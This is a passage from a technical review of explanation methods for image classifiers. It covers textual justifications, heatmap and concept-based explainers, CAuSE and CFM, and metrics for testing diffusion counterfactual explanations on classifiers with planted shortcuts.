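The first term is small when the generator gives a high probability to the sentences people wrote about the $N$ training photographs. For the second term, the generator produces its own sentences $\tilde w$, and the reward $R$ is high if they mention features that distinguish the class from others. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this reward.

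Neither term measures what drove the classifier's decision, and Hendricks and colleagues did not claim that either does. They distinguish introspective explanations, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", from justifications, such as "because it has red eyes", and chose justifications because these are more useful to people who know nothing about neural networks. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) describes such systems as working without access to a specific model. That may be slightly too strong, since slides on *Generating Visual Explanations* show that the generator receives the photograph as 8,192 numbers from a network's next-to-last layer. Still, training does not reward the generator for reporting how a classifier uses those numbers.

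The sentences were not always true of the photograph either. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, point out that if an attribute is common in a class, the generator can learn to mention it regardless of what the photograph shows. Their method generates 100 candidate sentences and splits each into phrases such as "red beak". A second model searches the photograph for each phrase and returns a box with a score, and a "phrase-critic" combines these into a score for the sentence. They trained the critic to score correct sentences higher than altered versions, in which, for instance, "yellow belly" had been changed to "yellow beak".

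This check catches mentions of beaks that aren't in the image, but it doesn't use the classifier. A cardinal's red beak can be visible and typical of the species even if it doesn't affect the classifier's decision. Hendricks and colleagues therefore call their explanations rationalisations.

A current vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, can write such justifications without special training. If someone shows it the unsmiling woman with the copyright tag and asks why a classifier answered "smiling", it might point to a slight lift at the corner of the mouth. That would be a reasonable guess for a typical smile classifier but wrong for this one. A more capable model would guess better, but it would have no more information about the classifier.

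In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) measured how often prompted models reach the same decision as the classifier they are supposed to explain, using classifiers that take a picture and a text together. When they prompted two small open models, LLaVA and PaLiGemma, to judge whether memes were offensive, agreement with the classifier was between 45.5 and 58.4 on the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect. On questions about pictures, LLaVA reached 88.1 without any examples of the classifier's decisions, probably because both LLaVA and the classifier could answer most of the questions correctly. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every answer for different reasons.

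### Adding a heatmap

A heatmap gives the language model some information about the classifier. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, pass it on in four steps:

1. Run the classifier and compute a heatmap for its answer, for example with Grad-CAM. Call the value at each pixel $v_{xy}$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Turn the heatmap into a mask with $M_{xy}=1/(1+e^{\alpha(\beta-v_{xy})})$.
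3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which blacks out everything except the highlighted regions.
4. Give a vision-language model the masked photograph and the predicted label. Ask it what is visible, whether this fits the label and what might explain the pattern, and have it score the match from 0 to 5.

With $\alpha=25$ and $\beta=0.4$, a pixel with a heatmap value of 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness, and one with a value of 0.2 keeps less than 1%. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the mask to the usual coloured overlay because the colours can hide the object. They read the texts for 200 images and accepted 79.4% of those that Gemini-1.5-flash wrote from masked photographs, compared with 54.2% of those it wrote from overlays. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 85.6% and 75.6%. Both are older models, and newer ones may handle overlays better.

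An acceptable text had to describe the picture correctly, match the predicted object and fit its own score. These criteria only test plausibility, since nobody checked whether the classifier used the properties the text mentioned. The scores have the same limitation because they measure how well the highlighted region covers the object. Human raters judged the same thing, and with a higher $\beta$, the correlation between the scores and the human ratings reached 0.64, close to the 0.71 between raters.

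The map does contribute the location. If it isolates the copyright tag, the language model can name the tag. But if it isolates the mouth, the language model has to guess which property of the mouth affected the decision, just as a human reader would. Two classifiers that respond to different properties of the mouth can give the language model identical input, so even a better language model could not tell them apart.

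This pipeline most easily detects shortcuts that lie away from the object. Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some on ordinary photographs and others on photographs in which the cats had a red dot in the top right corner. The share of images on which the classifier was wrong or the language model gave a low score averaged 49.5% for the classifiers trained with the dot and 28.7% for the others. The difference is a useful warning sign, though the rate for ordinary classifiers is also high. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it gives only 2 out of 5 when the map covers a small part of the object. It would cast suspicion on a classifier that recognises cats perfectly well by their ears, and would miss one that relies on an accidental link with fur colour.

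### Attaching words to channels

The missing information is still available just before Grad-CAM adds up its feature maps, or channels, to make the heatmap. The sum no longer shows which channels contributed. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that keeps the channels' weights and attaches a meaning to each channel.

It takes the meanings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and texts into vectors in the same space, where a picture lies close to the texts that describe it. For each channel $j$, TextCAM collects the training images that activate the channel most and those that activate it least, and converts both groups into CLIP vectors. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, then finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the groups. If the channel responds to stripes, this direction should point towards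 the vectors for striped things. To explain one decision, TextCAM adds up the directions:

$$T=\sum_j w_j\,a_j\,p_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the channel's weight for the predicted class, as in Grad-CAM, and $a_j$ is its average activation in the photograph. The last step looks for a few words whose vectors together come close to $T$:

$$\min_{\omega\ge0}\;\tfrac12\|T-E\omega\|_2^2+\alpha\|\omega\|_1+\beta\,\omega^\top G\,\omega$$

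Each column of $E$ is the vector for one word in the vocabulary, and $\omega$ contains a weight for each word. The second term keeps the number of words small. The third discourages near-synonyms, using the word similarities stored in $G$. TextCAM can also divide the channels among the chosen words and draw a separate heatmap for each word. For a photograph of an American egret, it linked "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" to different parts of the bird.

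Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which heatmaps cannot distinguish two classifiers. They drew scenes with a red or blue cube or ball and trained one classifier for shape and another for colour on the same frozen network. In their demonstration, the two heatmaps for a scene were nearly identical because both classifiers relied on the object. TextCAM gave the shape word for the shape classifier and the colour word for the colour classifier, and it was right in all 100 test scenes for each.

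This shows that the channel weights contain information that the heatmap loses. But the vocabulary had only six words, and the correct word was always the class itself ("ball" for the classifier that answers "ball"). A generator that repeated the label would have scored just as well, as long as the classifier was right. Finding a reason that differs from the label is harder.

A second experiment comes closer to that. Zhao and colleagues trained a shape classifier on scenes in which 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls red and 90% of cylinders yellow. They then switched off the 175 of its 2,048 channels that contained the most information about colour. Accuracy on scenes with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, and TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes while the heatmaps stayed much the same. This shift is the best evidence that the words reflect what the classifier uses. The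 gain in accuracy is weaker evidence about TextCAM, because a separate colour predictor chose the channels.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks on different kinds of pictures and found mostly shape words for sketches and more colour words for clip art. This fits expectations but may have a simpler cause. TextCAM determines what a channel means by comparing training images, and if these are all black line drawings, there are no colour differences for CLIP to detect, whatever the network has learned.

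### Drawing the important features first

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, narrow the explanation down to a handful of features. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, translated all of a classifier's features for a photograph into CLIP's space, and so tended to describe whatever dominated the picture. For a cat lying among cushions, it answered "cushions". Their own method, TEXTER, answered "whisker spots". It works as follows:

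1. Apply Integrated Gradients to the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels, with all zeros as the baseline, and keep the six features that contributed most to the decision.
2. Generate a "concept image" that activates these six features as strongly as possible. The program adjusts the image over 512 steps and keeps some of its statistics close to those of natural photographs.
3. Run the concept image through the classifier and translate the resulting features into CLIP's space with a linear map learned from training images.
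4. Compare the result with about 130 candidate phrases and return the three closest.

In transformers, the network design behind many recent image classifiers, single features tend to mix several patterns. For these networks, TEXTER first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the features as a longer list in which only a few are active at a time. The transformer ViT assigned 11% of the concept images to the class of the original photograph without the autoencoder and 99% with it. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 92% without an autoencoder. A low percentage would be a reason to distrust the explanation, but a high one is less informative because TEXTER selects the six features to raise the score of the photograph's class.

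The main comparison with Text-To-Concept is circular because Yamauchi and colleagues scored each method's phrases by their similarity to the concept images, and TEXTER had chosen its phrases for that similarity. When they scored the phrases against the original photographs, Text-To-Concept did better, but this only shows that its phrases describe the photographs well. A fairer test measures how the classifier responds to the parts of the photograph that the phrases describe. For each phrase, a program marked the matching region of the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues then computed the deletion score for these regions, where lower is better, and an insertion score, where higher is better, which measures the classifier's response as the regions are added to a blank image.

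| Classifier | Insertion: random phrases | Insertion: Text-To-Concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random phrases | Deletion: Text-To-Concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |

TEXTER did best with all three classifiers and with the two others that Yamauchi and colleagues tested, while Text-To-Concept was hardly better than phrases chosen at random. But the test turns each phrase back into a location so, as Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge, it can barely distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", because both cover much the same pixels. The test therefore confirms that TEXTER's phrases point to better locations, but not that they name the right property.

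The list of candidate phrases is another weakness. A language model writes about 100 phrases from the class name alone, and a vision-language model adds about 30 after seeing the photograph with its label. The explanation can therefore still reflect knowledge about the class instead of the classifier's reasons, as it did with the early justification generators. For the smile classifier, the list would contain teeth and raised corners but might not mention a copyright tag. TEXTER would then return the nearest phrase on the list, even if it had isolated exactly the features that respond to the tag. When explaining how transformers classified the bee eater, a bird, TEXTER returned phrases about pair bonding and mating displays. Yamauchi and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers use context, but these phrases may just have been the closest ones on the list to an odd-looking concept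 image.

### Training an explainer to imitate the classifier

TextCAM and TEXTER retrieve words from a list. The method of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, CAuSE, writes whole sentences and tries to tie them to the classifier during training. The classifier has an encoder $E$, which turns a picture and a text $z$ into a vector $E(z)$, and a final part $C_1$, which turns this vector into a decision. Both stay frozen. A small language model, GPT-2, receives $E(z)$ in place of its first word and writes the explanation. Another network condenses the language model's output into a vector, and a copy of the final part, $C_2$, has to reach the classifier's decision from it. The training loss has four parts:

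$$L=L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{imitate}}+L_{\text{swap}}+L_{\text{match}}$$

The first part compares the text with explanations that people wrote or checked, and the second compares the decisions of the two networks, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The third is stricter because it requires the networks to work alike inside as well as give the same answers. The program runs one example, records the activity of a random 20% of the neurons in $C_1$ and $C_2$, and pastes that activity into the run for a second example. Both decisions should then shift in the same way. The last part keeps the networks' weights similar.

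For the main test of faithfulness, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues nudge $E(z)$ until the classifier changes its decision and check whether the explainer changes with it. Some nudged vectors make the language model write nonsense, so the final score is the harmonic mean of the agreement and the share of usable texts. They measure plausibility with BLEU-4, which compares the wording with human explanations by counting shared sequences of up to four words. The table compares CAuSE with a version trained only on the text loss, both for the VisualBERT classifier.

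| Task | Faithfulness: text loss only | Faithfulness: CAuSE | BLEU-4: text loss only | BLEU-4: CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the meme offensive? | 38.9 | 51.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Does the picture support the sentence? | 59.2 | 63.8 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Questions about pictures | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

CAuSE beat the text-only version on this measure of faithfulness for all four classifiers and all three tasks. On ordinary test examples, the two versions of the VisualBERT explainer agreed with the classifier about equally often, so the difference appears only when something disturbs the classifier's internal state.

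Bandyopadhyay and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU scores to the explanations being faithful to the classifier, which may not reason as people do. In one example, the classifier answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?" The text-only version generated "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which resembled the human explanation. CAuSE generated "yes because it is black and white", which would reveal a shortcut if true. A simple check would be to ask the classifier about a colour version of the same photograph, but they do not report doing so.

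Some of the loss in plausibility probably comes from worse writing. Two people rated 150 explanations from each version on a five-point scale, and CAuSE scored 2.79 for fluency, against 3.09 for the other version. CAuSE scored slightly higher, 2.49 against 2.29, on whether the explanation gave a coherent reason for the classifier's answer.

A more basic problem is that the faithfulness score tests the stated decision, not the reason given for it. An explainer could score well by repeating the classifier's answer and adding an arbitrary reason. The link to the classifier also passes through the scores that GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary, which can give $C_2$ far more information than the short sentence contains. Training may therefore preserve the classifier's state in these scores, which the reader never sees, while the words after "because" still follow human habits of explanation.

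### Models built to explain themselves

If a classifier computes its decision from named concepts, nobody has to reconstruct the reason afterwards. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics took this approach with CFM, a model built on top of CLIP (*CFM*, 2026). idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes the model as an explanatory layer for powerful vision models.

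CFM divides the picture into patches and smooths their CLIP vectors so that patches with similar content get similar vectors. A sparse autoencoder then expresses each vector as a combination of about 12 of 8,192 concepts. The autoencoder is trained so that the first few concepts alone reconstruct the vector as well as possible, which makes them general, while later concepts add detail. Since each patch has its own combination of concepts, the model can show where in the picture a concept is active.

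To find out which concepts belong together, Wittenmayer and colleagues look at how often they occur in the same patch. Let $A_{vp}$ be the strength of concept $v$ in patch $p$. Concept $u$ becomes a parent of $v$ if

$$C_{uv}=\frac{\sum_{p:\,u,v\text{ active}}A_{vp}}{\sum_{p:\,v\text{ active}}A_{vp}}$$

exceeds a threshold. Suppose "turtle shell" is active in three patches with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and "turtle" is active in the first two of them. Then $C_{uv}$ is 5/6, or about 0.83. The parents also help with naming. The vector of a detailed concept describes only what it adds to its parents, so CFM first adds the parents' vectors back and then picks the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the sum.

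For classification, a linear layer multiplies each concept's strength by a weight for each class and adds up the results. These products give each concept's contribution to the decision without using gradients or a language model to estimate it. CFM was slightly less accurate than a linear layer on CLIP's ordinary features when classifying ImageNet photographs (78.9% against 80.2%), and slightly more accurate on the scenes of Places365 (55.4% against 55.1%).

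The names of the concepts are less certain than their contributions. Wittenmayer and colleagues showed people the pictures and regions that most strongly activated each of about 1,000 concepts. The raters found these mostly or completely consistent for more than half of the concepts, but many others mixed different things. Wittenmayer and colleagues also acknowledge that the naming still needs work. A wrong name would make even an exact contribution misleading. If the concept that responds to copyright tags were called "lettering on clothing", a reader would look in the wrong place. The concept's heatmap would help expose such an error.

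Users can also test a concept by switching it off. When Wittenmayer and colleagues connected CFM to a language model that writes captions, switching off the "cake" concept removed the cake from the caption but left the drink. CFM's explanations start from the concepts, so they don't show how CLIP computes the underlying vectors. Like C-VCE, the diffusion model with a built-in classifier, CFM explains its own decisions, not those of an existing classifier.

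Some vision-language models reason in words before they answer, but the reasoning they write may have little to do with how they reach the answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a saliency map to train such models to base their reasoning on the right part of the picture. Transformers pass information between words and image patches through attention, a set of weights that determines how much each one takes from the others. Gong and colleagues use these weights and the content they transmit to calculate how much each patch contributes directly to the score of a word in the answer. To count only information that passed through the written reasoning, they multiply the attention from patches to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to answer.

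The training uses 8,080 questions with a box that marks the relevant part of each picture. The model writes eight responses to a question, and the training shifts it towards those that earn more than the group's average. A response earns one point for a correct answer and one for the correct format. The third part of the reward is the share of saliency inside the box:

$$R_{\text{saliency}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{box}}s_i}{\sum_{i\in\text{image}}s_i}$$

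where $s_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$. On test questions from the same collection, this share rose from 19.3% for the original model to 30.1%. Similar training without the saliency reward reached 25.3%, so the reward accounts for a little under half of the improvement. It also seems to help the model answer correctly. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher than without it, and a version trained on the saliency reward alone, which never checked an answer, came within 0.6% of the full one.

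Gong and colleagues show that the model takes more of its information from the places that people consider relevant, but this does not establish their conclusion that its reasoning has become more faithful. As with any comparison against boxes drawn by people, a map that accurately showed the model using a shortcut would get a very low score. Training could improve the model by teaching it to stop using the shortcut, but a higher score would not show that its explanations had become more faithful. The reward also does not compare the saliency map with the written explanation. A model could take all its information from the mouth and write that the corners are raised, yet still be responding to lipstick.

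## Testing whether a generated image shows what the classifier uses

A generated image is easier to test than a written explanation, because you can feed it back into the classifier and see whether the decision changes. But a changed decision does not prove that the image explains the original one. The decision may have changed because of an adversarial change too faint to see, while the visible changes came from the generator's biases and had no effect. The scores that most papers report cannot rule this out.

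### What the usual scores measure

Guo and colleagues evaluated MaskDiME with a typical set of scores. One is the flip rate, the share of the classifier's decisions that a method changes. It shows whether the method works at all, but it depends on the target class. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) applied DVCE to ImageNet photographs. It flipped 95% of the decisions of ConvNeXt, a large modern classifier, when the target class was similar, such as leopard for a cheetah. The rate fell to 72% with ten other targets, many of them unrelated, such as volcano or pizza.

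FID measures realism. A network trained to recognise objects turns every image into a vector. If the vectors of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Split FID (sFID) is a stricter version of FID that never compares a counterfactual with its own original. It randomly divides the photographs into two halves and averages the result over ten splits. However, a photograph with an invisible adversarial pattern still looks real, so it scores well on both FID and sFID.

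Similarity scores measure whether the counterfactual still shows the same thing as the original. For faces, a face recognition network turns both images into vectors, and the score is either the cosine similarity of the vectors or the share of pairs that the network classifies as the same person. For other images, a general-purpose network supplies the vectors.

The number of attributes changed is meant to show whether an edit is focused. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes it, a second network predicts the 40 CelebA attributes for the original and edited images, and the score is the average number that differ. If the smile classifier relies on the copyright tag, the correct counterfactual changes none of the 40 attributes. An invisible adversarial change, the worst kind of explanation, probably changes none of them either, so it would get the same score.

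All these scores except the flip rate tend to improve as the picture changes less. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found in experiments that some common metrics rate tiny adversarial-like changes above proper counterfactuals. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) leave out FID and similarity in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They argue that FID measures a set of images instead of a single explanation, and that similarity favours many faint changes over one clear change. Their paper introduces DiDAE, a fast method that edits one property at a time.

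### Asking other classifiers

An adversarial example often exploits a weakness of one network, so it may not fool a second classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues based the oracle score on this. Väth and colleagues define the score as the share of generated images for which both classifiers predict the same class, but they prefer to count how often the second classifier predicts the target class, since two classifiers can also agree on a wrong class.

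Väth and colleagues kept the diffusion model and the 300 photographs the same and changed only the classifier that DVCE explained. The third column shows the lowest and highest share of images that other trained classifiers assigned to the target class. The FID values are comparable only with each other, because they were calculated with a small version of FID.

| Classifier under study | Flip rate | Target class according to other classifiers | FID |
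|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 1.16 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.94 |
| Robust classifier | 84% | 66–76% | 1.87 |
| AlexNet with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 1.18 |

The robust classifier has the lowest flip rate of the four trained classifiers and the worst FID, but its counterfactuals changed the other classifiers' decisions most often. A reader who chose by flip rate and FID would have preferred ConvNeXt, whose counterfactuals mostly failed to change the other classifiers' decisions.

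Väth and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifiers rather than the method. In their view, most of these classifiers rely on features that do not really define the class, and an explanation should reveal that. This is a fair point, but it also makes an independent classifier unsuitable for testing explanations. If the smile classifier relies on the tag, removing the tag changes its decision but should not affect a classifier trained on photographs without tags. The test would then count the correct explanation as an adversarial example.

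### Five stricter tests

Bender and colleagues, who developed SCE, replace the independent judge with a model trained to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights. The imitation should learn to rely on the tag as well, but it is less likely to share the classifier's accidental weaknesses. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also change the imitation's decision:

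$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

The dominant-feature rate tests whether the counterfactuals change the feature that matters most. It is for test cases with two known features, such as the tag and the mouth:

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the stronger feature outweighs the other one, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change the stronger feature. If the tag decides 80% of the cases in which tag and mouth disagree, but only 60% of the counterfactuals change the tag, the rate is 75%. The rate exceeds 100% if the counterfactuals change the stronger feature more often than it outweighs the other one. Bender and colleagues treat a higher rate as better, which makes little sense above 100%. The DiDAE paper corrects this by calculating $e^{-|\ln r|}$ from a similar ratio $r$,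 so 0.8 and 1.25 both score 0.8.

Sparsity and diversity use an encoder $e$ that describes a picture as a list of meaningful properties, such as the 40 face attributes. Let $\Delta=e(x)-e(\tilde x)$ be the difference between the original and the counterfactual. Then

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)},\qquad \text{Diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)$$

The average leaves out the largest entry. If one property changes by 4 units and the others by 1 on average, sparsity is 0.75. Diversity compares two counterfactuals for the same photograph. It is 0 if both change the same properties in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different ones.

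Repair gain measures whether the explanations are useful. A simulated user with access to the right answers checks whether each counterfactual changed the feature that should count, such as the mouth, or only a shortcut. The classifier then goes through another round of training with this feedback. The gain is the share of its errors that disappears:

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

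The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is a gain of 50%. The test photographs must not contain the artificial link between shortcut and class. Otherwise, a classifier that still used the shortcut would look accurate.

### Four methods and a copyright tag

Bender and colleagues applied these tests to a smile classifier with a planted tag. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. The fourth column shows the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate.

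| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flips in both models per 1,000 attempts | Dominant-feature rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 190 | 70.0% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 110 | 74.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 85 | 86.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 940 | 81.7% | 72.5% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

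In 1,000 attempts, DiME flips 885 decisions and ACE flips 340, but only 110 of DiME's flips carry over to the imitation, compared with 190 of ACE's. ACE's counterfactuals also gave the larger repair gain, removing over a third of the errors, while DiME's removed almost none. The flip rate therefore ranks these two methods in the wrong order. The non-adversarial rate ranks all four methods in the same order as the repair gain, while the dominant-feature rate favours FastDiME, whose counterfactuals barely helped.

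The results were similar for a second classifier, a vision transformer trained on the same task. DiME had the highest flip rate, 90.0%, but the lowest repair gain, −0.4%, which means the classifier became slightly worse.

These problems would have been easy to miss on ordinary face photographs without the tag, where 91% of DiME's flips, 78% of FastDiME's and 98% of ACE's carried over to the imitation. Many comparisons of counterfactual methods use a plain smile classifier, so they provide little evidence of how the methods perform when a classifier has learned a shortcut.

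SCE's results call for some caution because its developers also designed the benchmark. SCE searches for counterfactuals on an imitation of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate is measured on another imitation, so the test resembles the search. The diversity score also rewards SCE for forcing its second counterfactual to differ from the first. Bender and colleagues' own ablation suggests that forcing this difference matters little for repair, at least on a simple task. When they stopped forcing it, diversity fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the repair gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%.

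SCE's lead over ACE also shrank in a later experiment. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, repaired another smile classifier that relied on a planted tag. Its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 79.6% with SCE and to 79.4% with ACE, so both methods removed about 58% of its errors.

### High scores for unhelpful pictures

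The non-adversarial rate, sparsity and diversity are calculated only from successful attempts, so a method can score well on them while failing on nearly every photograph. This happened with ACE on Square, an artificial task in which the classifier judges whether a small square on a plain background is light or dark. In training, the brightness of the background usually matches that of the square, and the background is easier to learn because it covers more of the picture. ACE flipped only 3.4% of decisions on this task. Those flips had a non-adversarial rate of 100% and a sparsity of 99.5%, but the repair gain was zero.

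Later papers therefore count flips in both models as a share of all attempted photographs. Let $f$ be the classifier, $f_{\text{sur}}$ the imitation, $\tilde x_i$ the counterfactual for photograph $i$ and $y$ the target class. The non-adversarial flip rate over $N$ photographs is

$$\mathrm{NAFR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[f(\tilde x_i)=y\big]\;\mathbf 1\big[f_{\text{sur}}(\tilde x_i)=y\big]$$

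where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. This catches methods that rarely succeed, but even a picture that convinces both models can be a poor explanation.

In one example from the DiDAE paper, a classifier trained to recognise blond hair had learned to use a person's sex as a shortcut, because almost none of the men in its training data were blond. Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with five other methods, including a diffusion autoencoder (DAE), which redraws a photograph from a compact description and can edit the photograph by changing that description. The figures for DiME and SCE come from one run each, and the others are averages over four runs.

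| Method | Non-adversarial flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6% | 95.4% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| DiME | 19.5% | 19.9% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| FastDiME | 8.4% | 28.5% | 35.3% | 13.1% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 82.7% | 61.1% | 35.5% |

Almost all of DAE's flips carried over to the imitation, but its average repair gain was 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points between runs. DiME had by far the lowest non-adversarial rate and still repaired more errors. This is probably because DAE has only one editing direction for each classifier, which visibly changes hair colour, sex and make-up at once. Since the hair colour does change, the simulated user has no reason to object to the picture, and the classifier learns nothing about its shortcut. The non-adversarial rate therefore shows that the flips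 are robust, but not which of the changes caused them.

SCE's high scores have another weakness. Bender and colleagues examined 16 randomly drawn photographs, including every attempt, and found that SCE often added masks and textures to people's faces. Such a pattern can fool both the classifier and its imitation because both were trained on similar data. Showing a random sample, including the failures, is an easy check that any paper could include.

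A low flip rate can also be misleading. DiDAE often changed only the hair or only the sex, as intended, but the classifier relied on both. The unchanged feature was still evidence for the original class, so whether the decision flipped was close to chance. A method that changes both features at once will flip more decisions but explain less about what the classifier uses.

Bender and colleagues conclude that repair gain should count most, since it is the only score based on how accurately the repaired classifier labels real photographs. That is reasonable, though DiDAE also does best on repair gain here, and its result averages four runs while SCE's comes from one. The sparsity score also favours DiDAE, because the encoder used to compute it had learned from the same hair and sex labels that determine DiDAE's edits. The two papers' sparsity scores are not comparable, because the formula has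 changed. If there are only two properties and they change by 4 units and 1 unit, the 2025 formula gives 0.75 and the 2026 formula gives 0.49.

### Repair gain without a good explanation

A positive repair gain does not prove that the counterfactuals revealed anything about the classifier. The repair experiments of October 2025 included a baseline called DiffAug, which alters the training photographs at random with the same diffusion model but without using the classifier. On the copyright-tag task, retraining with DiffAug's images raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1%, compared with 62.1% for DiME's counterfactuals and 60.6% for FastDiME's.

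The feedback itself adds information. Bender and colleagues found that their repair method also improved classifiers trained without any planted shortcut, and they suggest that it had passed on knowledge about other, unknown shortcuts. When the simulated user accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, the classifier's accuracy dropped to chance. In the DiDAE paper, one run on the blond-hair task had a gain of 32.7% when an accurate classifier judged every counterfactual. With the same method of producing counterfactuals, the gain was 20.9% when a person judged whole groups of them at once.

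The gain also varies widely between papers. Square appears in four papers with Bender as first author, the other being Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, an early version of the DiDAE paper. These are the repair gains they report, with the accuracies in the October 2025 paper converted into gains:

| Method | June 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
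|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 8.8% | 66.3% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.6% |

SCE's result is stable, but DiME's rises from 9.3% in the original benchmark to 69.1% in the DiDAE paper. DiME's counterfactuals do not seem to have improved. The share of its attempts that flipped both the classifier and the imitation was 9.1% in June 2025, 6.0% in January 2026 and 8.0% in October 2026. The rise must therefore come mainly from the classifier that needed repair or from the repair itself.

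In June 2025, the classifier was a network already trained on ordinary photographs and then adapted to Square, whereas both 2026 papers trained it from scratch. The measure of accuracy also changed slightly, to an average over four groups of pictures. Neither change can explain the jump between January and October 2026, because each applies to both 2026 papers. The shortcut was also equally strong, with the background matching the square in 98% of the training pictures. The October 2025 paper gives a correlation of 0.96, which is equivalent to a 98% match if the two classes are equally common.

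The remaining possible explanations are the repair procedure, the generator's settings and chance. In October 2026, a filter removed counterfactuals that had not flipped the classifier, looked unlike the training data or came from images the classifier had already got wrong. Every method had the same budget of 800 counterfactuals for training and 200 for validation. If the earlier procedure lacked this filter, the retraining would have included many of DiME's failed counterfactuals. If the 800 are those left after filtering, a method that rarely succeeds can also compensate by making more attempts. Bender and colleagues write in the DiDAE paper that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough for a large improvement on a simple dataset, and Square is very simple.

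Chance alone is unlikely to explain the DiME result, since its standard deviation over four runs was only 3.5 points. It could well explain the ACE result, which had a standard deviation of 38.8 points, the same as its average. Those figures would fit two runs that achieved nothing and two that removed 78% of the errors. The best way to settle the question would be to run both repair procedures on the same set of DiME counterfactuals. Until someone does this, repair gains can only be compared within one paper.

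### Planting a shortcut

People who want to test a method on their own data can plant a shortcut, as Bender and colleagues did with the tag. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a mark to most of the training pictures of one class and few of the other, or select the training pictures so that an existing feature predicts the class.
2. Train the classifier and check that it relies on the shortcut.
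3. Generate counterfactuals and count how many change the shortcut, how many change the feature that should count, and how many change both.
4. Repeat the test with a weaker shortcut and with none. The counterfactuals should then change the shortcut less often.

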